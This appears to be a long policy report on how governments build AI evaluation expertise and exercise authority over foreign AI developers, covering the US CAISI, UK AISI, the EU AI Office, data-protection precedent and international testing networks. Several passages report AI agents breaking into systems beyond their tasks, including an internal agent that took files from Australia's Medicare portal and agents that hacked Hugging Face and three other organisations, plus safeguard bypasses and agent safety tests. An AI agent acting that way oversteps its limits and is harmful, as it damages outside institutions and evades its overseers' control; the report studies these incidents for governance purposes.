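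Gailmard and Patty concluded that a government can get expert officials only by accepting some politicisation, because the people who bother to learn are those with views about policy. Secure jobs encourage officials to learn, since they may need years to benefit from what they have learned. The argument is weaker for AI evaluators, whose testing skills are also valuable to developers. It applies better to knowledge that only a government can use, such as how its departments would respond to an AI incident.

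### The US centre in 2026

In 2026 the White House replaced the US centre's director and restricted what the centre could publish. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns used to work at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its technology. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising where he had worked. But a Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through onboarding.

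His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

The centre also lost control over its findings. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Secrecy has some justification,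 because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to allow publication as far as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

The pause was only partial. In July the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later, on another Chinese model, which the centre had tested with AISI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The public therefore learned something about American models, but only as a comparison. All the assessments NIST lists since the June order are of Chinese models.

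The centre played a small part in the decision to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people with access to the president. They included his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and several business leaders. Fall was reportedly briefed on the technology, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the tests apparently had little influence on the outcome.

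In the delegation model, politicians might bypass an agency because it knows too little (a high s²) or wants something different (a high b). Distrust of the centre's goals seems the better explanation here. Its staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, and Transformer reports that many people rate its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. It also had good access to models. NIST (2026) noted when announcing new testing agreements in May that developers frequently gave the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The reported objection to Burns was about his former employer, not his ability.

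The model fits less well in other ways. Its legislature either hands a decision to experts or makes it without their help, but the White House could read the test results and still decide for itself. Politicians also had good reason to keep this decision, because export controls affect trade and diplomacy, and tests of an AI model's hacking ability can't settle those questions. It is more worrying that they seem to have given the tests little weight, though outsiders relying on anonymous sources cannot be sure.

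The United States also has both Congress and the president directing the same agency. Suppose the centre's goal starts at a distance of 1 from that of Congress, with s² = 1, and pressure from the president moves it to a distance of 2. Congress's expected loss rises from 1² + 1 = 2 to 2² + 1 = 5, although the staff are as skilled as before. If Congress decided alone, its expected loss would be 4. Congress therefore has reason to protect the centre from the White House, even when it trusts the centre's specialists.

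### Closeness to the president

The centre is formally "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. In November, however, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising it. Staff were now to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

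There is a good case for keeping the specialists close to the White House, which will make the biggest AI decisions whether or not the centre is involved. Specialists in another department may hear about those decisions too late. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Government Executive's *White House*. Specialists could probably influence that report more by seeing Clayton's staff every week than by sending them a memo.

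Congress sets the centre's budget but cannot judge its work if only the White House sees the results. An adviser whom the president can remove within days also has reason to soften bad news. The centre could partly avoid these problems by briefing the White House first and then publishing an unclassified summary by a fixed date, whether or not the White House likes the results.

### Bills to put the centre in statute

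The bill that the House science committee advanced in June would give the centre's existing work a basis in law. The committee's vote was unanimous, and in July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told members that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thought the centre would eventually need about five times the bill's $20 million a year, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him. Politicians from both parties want to strengthen the centre, which is some evidence that Huber and McCarty's trap does not apply to it.

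A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit specialists, who could expect their jobs to survive a change of president. It would not by itself give the centre's findings more influence. Transformer's account of the bill includes no new power over developers, and nobody in the federal government would have to follow the centre's advice. If Congress wants to prevent another pause like the one in June, it could require the centre to publish its findings and limit the grounds for keeping them secret.

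Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws, and it has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

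The committee's bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some members have discussed putting it in another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main task is to promote economic growth. In the model's terms, they want a parent department with a smaller b. The Energy Department has its own interests too, including agreements with AI companies about supercomputers.

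### Why AISI appears to have more influence

The British institute, AISI, has no more legal power than the American centre, yet it appears to have more influence. Transformer compared the safety documents that developers publish for their models and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that the American centre found. AISI also works with other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

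The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. AISI has several times the American centre's money and staff, so it should find more. The American centre may also report faults privately or in classified form. Both companies had earlier described working with both bodies to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

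AISI's example suggests that specialists can work close to a leader without being silenced. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so AISI was close to the top of government even before ministers planned to move it into the prime minister's office. It still publishes its work, and in November Burnham read its directors' warning aloud to MPs. This was a fairly easy test, because Burnham wanted international action on AI and the warning supported him. It would be a harder test if AISI found a serious fault in a model from a company that ministers hoped would invest in Britain.

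AISI also has more influence over details than over whether a company releases a model, because fixing a vulnerability improves the product while cancelling a release loses the company money. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. If it publicly called for binding rules, it could lose the companies' goodwill.

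### What changes of government do to staff

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, examined federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011. Presidential elections made senior career officials, who can keep their jobs when presidents change, more likely to leave, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. The researchers also found some signs that officials just below them stayed longer, perhaps hoping for the vacant posts.

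Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu combined personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations for *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They found large partisan swings among political appointees but none in the civil service as a whole. The two results are compatible because senior career officials are a small part of the civil service.

Spenkuch and colleagues then found that when a procurement officer and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns on the officer's contracts were higher by 8% of the average overrun. They compared the same officers before and after a change of president, so differences in ability between Democrats and Republicans could not explain the result. They thought lower morale was the likely cause.

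This effect is modest, and nobody has measured anything similar for AI evaluators. Evaluators may react more strongly than procurement officers, because many of them took a pay cut to influence policy and could quickly find a job at a developer. The Associated Press reported departures from the American centre but did not say how many staff had left or why. To find out whether politics is driving people out, the centre's next director could ask departing staff why they are leaving and compare their answers with those from AISI.

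### The democratic objection to rule by experts

Even an agency with perfect knowledge and secure staff might be the wrong body to decide. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against "guardianship," meaning rule by people supposedly better qualified than the public. Applied to AI, the objection is that knowing how to test a model does not give someone special authority to decide how much risk to accept. The people who must live with that decision should be able to remove whoever makes it, and voters cannot do that with a civil servant.

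The US Senate Commerce Committee made a similar complaint, arguing that "unelected bureaucrats have outsized power to direct agencies' activities" regardless of who is president. It wanted Congress to take a more active role.

Delegating to specialists works only if elected officials can tell when the specialists have gone beyond their task. Defenders of delegation argue that officials can set the goals, leave the technical means to specialists and take the power back if they dislike the results, but goals and means are hard to separate. An evaluator with uncertain results must decide how much evidence justifies a warning, and that depends on how bad she thinks a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, she should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. If they are equally bad, she should wait until it is above 50%. A minister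 who has never handled an AI evaluation can still choose between these two policies, and should tell the evaluators which one to follow.

Another reply is that taking power from specialists does not necessarily give it to voters. Several people who reportedly influenced the Mythos and Fable decision were business leaders with no public office. Wiles and Bessent are unelected too, although they answer to a president whom voters chose. Secrecy makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential.

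These replies support letting specialists decide narrow technical questions under published instructions, while elected officials decide how much risk to accept. They do not justify letting an evaluator ban a model on her own judgement. If a minister had to publish her reasons whenever she rejected the specialists' advice, voters could at least see who made the choice.

### American courts after Loper Bright

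In the United States, judges also limit what agencies can decide. From 1984, under the Chevron doctrine, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They may find an agency's reading persuasive, but they cannot defer to it merely because the law is unclear.

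The change could matter a good deal. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) covers more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77% of the time when courts applied the Chevron doctrine, but about 39% when judges decided without deference. The gap probably overstates the doctrine's effect, because judges may have chosen to apply it in cases where the agency's reading was already stronger.

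At the hearing in January 2024, Justice Elena Kagan used the example of a future AI law, arguing that Congress could not foresee every question it would raise and would not want courts to fill the gaps. If Congress told an agency to restrict "dangerous" AI models, a judge would now have the final say over what "dangerous" meant, whereas before *Loper Bright* the agency could usually have relied on its own reasonable definition. The judge would still give weight to the agency's factual findings, such as how often a model broke into a test network.

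Congress can still delegate, but it must do so more clearly. It could restrict models that the agency "determines to be dangerous", and list the abilities and evidence that the agency should consider. A court would then check that the agency had stayed within those limits and reasoned properly. This partly answers the democratic objection, because elected legislators would have chosen what to hand over. But Congress would have to anticipate which of the law's terms will be disputed as the technology changes every few months. The ruling makes little difference to the US centre's current work, since voluntary agreements don't depend on an agency's power to interpret a law, but it would matter if Congress let the centre license auditors.

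### Whether governments lack will or expertise

Some critics think governments could already regulate AI well enough if they wanted to, so hiring more specialists would make little difference. The American record gives them some support. The centre had skilled staff and access to the models, but the White House gave it little say. Another 50 evaluators would not have changed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vice President Vance praised that preference when the administration presented its accord with the companies in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

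The Mythos and Fable decision is harder to attribute to a lack of will, because the administration was willing to restrict one of the country's leading AI companies. But it seems to have made little use of its own specialists. A government that acts with little input from its specialists may restrict the wrong model, or lift a restriction because a company lobbied well.

Europe's AI Office has legal powers that the American centre lacks, but it has struggled to hire people who can use them, so more expertise would probably help most in Brussels. Britain's AISI has the specialists, but ministers have hesitated for years over giving it legal powers. More political will would probably help most there and in Washington.

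Expertise can also create the political will to act. A politician who has never heard a credible warning has little reason to confront an AI company, and AISI's letter gave Burnham material for a public case. But governments can also use expertise as an excuse to delay unpopular decisions by asking for one more study. Officials could make this harder by stating before the tests begin which results would lead them to act.

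Timing is perhaps the best reason to build expertise before there is political will to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that little might happen until AI frightened or hurt people, and that interest in strengthening the American centre could then rise suddenly. Congress could approve the money within weeks of such an accident, but new evaluators would still need security clearances and time to learn the job. The government would therefore have to rely on its existing staff for the first months.

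## Authority over AI systems built and run in other countries

Most governments would have little control over the leading AI developers even if they hired every specialist they needed, because those companies are based in other countries. To oversee a foreign developer, a government needs the legal authority to regulate it, the power to enforce those rules, and practical access to the developer's systems, and it can have one of these without the others.

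### Making a rule, enforcing it and reaching the system

International lawyers call a state's right to make rules "jurisdiction to prescribe". A state can normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. Many states also claim the right to regulate foreign conduct that threatens their security or has substantial effects at home. On that basis, Britain could make an extraterritorial law, which binds conduct or companies abroad. Such a law could cover an AI agent in California that breaks into a British hospital's computers.

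"Jurisdiction to adjudicate" is a court's power to hear a case, and "jurisdiction to enforce" is the power to make people comply, for instance by searching an office or seizing money. A state can mostly enforce its laws only within its own borders. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France objected when Turkey prosecuted a French officer after a collision at sea. The international court of the time held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. British inspectors therefore cannot search a data centre in San Francisco unless the United States agrees, even if Parliament passes a law allowing it. British authorities can act against a company's London office, its British bank accounts and its sales to British customers.

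Practical access means being able to test the model or read the developer's records. AISI often has this access only because the developer consents. An amendment British ministers proposed in October 2026 would give them a legal right over foreign AI companies, but its effect would depend largely on what each company has to lose in Britain.

### Ways to get at a foreign model

The simplest way for a government to get access to a foreign model is to ask the developer, as AISI does, but the developer can stop cooperating at any time. In autumn 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham neither confirmed nor denied this when the Liberal Democrat leader asked him about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still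 working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, which leaves open whether it had Anthropic's newest model.

The EU also relied on goodwill before its legal powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. When access depends on an offer, the developer decides who sees the model and on what terms. The Commission now plans a "blueprint" on who should get access to advanced models and under what conditions, its technology chief said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. She also wants the EU to be better able to evaluate models itself by 2027.

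A state can set conditions for entering its market, such as passing a test or appointing a local representative. This works if the company wants the customers more than it dislikes the conditions. A state can also make companies answer questions and fine them for false answers, though officials still need an independent way to detect the false ones.

The country where a developer is based can search the developer's offices, question its staff and order it to stop. Other governments can ask that country for help, but it has its own interests, and the US centre's job includes opposing some foreign regulation.

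Finally, a state can block a service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had argued that European law did not apply to it. Such an order can hurt a company that wants to sell to Italians, but it does much less to limit the use of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, which people can run on their own computers.

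### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act sets conditions for access to the EU market and lets officials make requests that companies must answer. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, which gives officials someone to contact but does not bring the company's computers or staff into their territory.

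Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for these models, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. A national authority that suspects a problem can ask the Commission to step in, but cannot open its own case under those rules. A typical case could go through four steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents or information. It must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
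2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk on the scale of the whole EU. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
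4. Under Article 101, it can fine the company, after sending it preliminary findings and letting it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model, but Articles 91 and 92 give officials no right to search the developer's offices.

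The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post that was still vacant in autumn 2025.

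The Office then turned to two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

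On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. In September another spokesperson had said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So in its first four months of enforcement, the Commission mostly asked questions. An open letter described by Uuk urged it to move on to evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. The letter also called for staff who could verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

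OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told the press in October that this puts the incidents outside the Act. But Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, and under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", though this limit may not apply to an agent that escaped from a test, because the test was not meant to reach the real world.

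If a company's duties for a model begin only when it releases that model, the Act gives the Commission little authority over the months when the company uses its strongest models internally, with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

### Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a member said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same debate, the minister said the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. Anthropic may have had to cut off all its users because it could not check their citizenship in time.

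AISI had tested both models, Mythos and Fable, before release, and the National Cyber Security Centre had worked on advice to British companies about the risks. This access did not give Britain a say in the United States' decision to withdraw the models. The minister told the Lords that the government was "in touch" with the United States, but that American export control decisions were not for her to discuss. Britain had also been unable to stop Anthropic from releasing the models in the first place. Another peer said AISI had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister did not dispute this, and replied that AISI had tested the models and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with the risks.

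Foreign users risk depending on a model when another country's government controls their access to it. A British company using Mythos to find holes in its own software would have lost access partway through, while attackers who had already found a hole could still exploit it. According to Transformer, American officials later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so foreign users again had to wait for a decision from Washington.

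Several peers wanted Britain to build its own model. One, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, thought this would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The government preferred to spend £1.6 billion on British AI companies and hardware, hoping to make products that other countries cannot do without. A model that cost millions would probably be much less capable than Mythos, but it might be good enough to keep some public services running during another cut-off. Neither plan would give Britain authority over an American model that someone used against British systems.

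### The Medicare breach

An AI system harmed Australia in 2026 even though the country had no relationship with it. At around 4am on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. The agent took public and non-public files from the portal, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

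The government's documents show that OpenAI's security team, while reviewing billions of earlier runs, had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). It had sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

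A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 29 days to three. The EU, which has a reporting rule, seems to have fared better after the Hugging Face hack, since Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified it under the AI Act. But such a duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach. To shorten that period, regulators would have to require better monitoring of agents, which they could check only with access to the company's records. Australia was responsible for the last nine days of delay, and could shorten them by giving developers an emergency contact staffed day and night.

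Australia probably had the right to apply its law, because the agent acted on a server that belonged to its government. Applying it is harder, because computer crime laws usually require a person to have intended the break-in, and OpenAI's staff had asked only for research. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If it includes a reporting duty, the penalties will have to matter to companies whose staff and computers are mostly outside Australia.

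### Whether companies apply EU rules worldwide

A country like Australia might benefit from European rules without enforcing any of its own. In *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article and 2020 book, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how companies often apply EU rules to their products everywhere because making one version is cheaper than making two. She called this the "de facto" Brussels effect. In the "de jure" effect, other governments copy EU laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to do the same.

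Bradford named five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator must have the capacity to enforce its rules, and it must choose strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or too expensive for companies to treat the regulated market separately, a condition Bradford called non-divisibility.

The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, so a developer would normally lose a lot of money by leaving that market. A developer short of computing power would lose less, because it could sell the capacity it had reserved for Europeans to customers elsewhere.

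The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is weaker because the AI Office is short of specialists. The rules are also mixed in strictness, as the EU has postponed those for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models. The EU is also no longer alone, since Illinois requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. A reader in Australia therefore cannot tell whether such a framework was published because of EU or Illinois law.

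Consumers do not move, so a developer cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters from California to Singapore. But this condition concerns products that companies sell. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. OpenAI could have run it without having any European customers, and avoiding the incident would not have required giving any up.

Non-divisibility depends on the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sells €2 billion a year in the EU and €20 billion elsewhere. If the EU requires a safety test that costs €50 million, the developer pays once and has a tested model for the whole world. If the EU instead requires a safeguard that makes the product less useful and reduces sales by 2%, the developer loses €40 million in the EU and would lose another €400 million by applying the safeguard elsewhere. If a separate European version costs €30 million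 to maintain, the developer will make one.

Some companies already choose to keep AI products out of the EU. Meta's licences for several of its open-weight models that handle images excluded people and companies based there. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reports that Apple has not launched its Siri AI in the EU, although Virkkunen said that nothing in the EU's Digital Markets Act was stopping it. Apple's decision shows that a company can keep an AI product out of the EU, but it is little evidence of the AI Act's effects, because the Digital Markets Act is a competition law.

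In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect for parts of the EU's AI rules. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for high-risk systems from large American companies. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can test that prediction. For frontier models, the effect should be strongest for rules about how developers train and test a model, and weakest for rules about what users can do with it.

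### What happened with data protection

The EU has a longer record of enforcing rules against foreign technology companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Companies' first reactions provided evidence both for and against Bradford's theory. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook instead switched about 1.5 billion non-European users from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, which put them outside the law's scope.

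The GDPR leaves enforcement to national authorities. When a case crosses borders, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities issues a binding decision. This system spares a company from 27 separate investigations, but it gives a lot of work to the country with the most headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, among others.

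Critics soon blamed it for delays. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Privacy campaigners complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect, and the Irish regulator announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

The regulator replied that the critics had counted only formal decisions, not the complaints it had settled. It reported that by the end of 2021 it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it led. It also argued that decisions against rich companies must be thorough enough to survive an appeal, and noted that its fines made up about two-thirds of the European total in 2022.

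Both sets of figures can be right, because most complaints are much simpler than an investigation of how Facebook handles data. The fines are weaker evidence in the regulator's favour than they look, because other authorities made it increase or impose some of them. The regulator had proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and imposed €225 million in 2021 after the board intervened. It had not proposed any fine in the case that ended with Meta's record €1.2 billion penalty in 2023.

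The EU adopted a procedural reform in November 2025. From April 2027, lead authorities will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more for complicated cases. It also sets common rules for handling complaints and sharing information early. The privacy group noyb, which had brought many of the slow cases, objected that the new procedures would be too complicated to speed anything up.

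Article 88 of the AI Act avoids the Irish bottleneck by giving the Commission the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. This also prevents a small country from going easy on a company that employs thousands of its people. But central enforcement can be slow, and it concentrates diplomatic pressure on one institution. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. That same month, the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country over what it called censorship of American platforms. One of them was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the law. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and took as long as the one against X, it would end in early 2029, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model several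 times.

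## Cooperation between national authorities

A regulator with no power over a foreign developer may have a colleague abroad who can test the developer's models or question its staff. Agencies of different states that cooperate directly, usually without a treaty, form what political scientists call a transgovernmental network. Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) describes many such networks among regulators, judges and legislators who dealt with their foreign counterparts without going through diplomats.

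A treaty binds whole states under international law and usually needs approval from their parliaments. An international organisation, such as the World Health Organization, has its own staff, budget and legal identity. A network may have only a memorandum of understanding and a yearly meeting. Its members can start work within weeks, but they can stop without breaking any law. Kal Raustiala argued in *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002) that networks more often supplement treaties than replace them, partly because officials who already work together carry out treaties better.

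### What networks can and cannot do

Members of a network can share findings, for instance by warning each other about a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They can agree on test methods, so that results from Seoul and Ottawa can be compared. They can also divide the testing among themselves.

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's test instead of repeating it. Chemicals regulators have done this since 1981 through a system run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If a laboratory in one member country tests a pesticide by the agreed methods, the other members must accept its data, though each country still decides whether to allow the pesticide. OECD members made the commitment to accept data binding, which most networks of national authorities cannot do.

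Without binding commitments, members may be tempted to let others do the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a model costs £3 million and the result is worth £2 million to each of ten countries. No country acting alone would pay for a test. If each country tests one model and shares the result, each pays £3 million and gets £20 million of information, a gain of £17 million. But a country that skips its own test pays nothing and still gets £18 million of information from the other nine. The network can prevent this by sharing results only with members that contribute.

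Conflicting interests are harder to manage. If a bad test result would cost a country's developer £50 million in sales, that country loses more by sharing the result than it gains from all the other members' tests. Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) that networks deal badly with such conflicts, because officials answer to their own governments and nobody can enforce their agreements. The US centre has such a conflict, since its job includes defending American companies against foreign rules.

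### The institutes' network and its joint tests

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. According to NIST, the members' priorities were safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting tests, and sharing information widely. The American institute was the network's first chair.

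A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the British and American bodies had also dropped "safety" from their names.

The network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024 that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. The pilot was mainly meant to expose problems with the testing methods.

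Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. The exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, according to the official report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that in Kiswahili, the models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

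The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. AISI led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's strand, in which two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a password hidden among the tweets that the agent had to post. Human annotators judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

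The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best pass rates were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools.

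Safeguards had a pass rate of about 40% in English, compared with roughly 35% overall. But the English figure comes from only 312 runs and has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so chance could explain the difference.

The results were more informative about the testing itself. Two other AI models judged the agents and disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language. The models were usually more lenient, and in one task they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that replaced human annotators with AI to save money would therefore get its least reliable results in languages that developers already serve poorly.

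### The network in 2026

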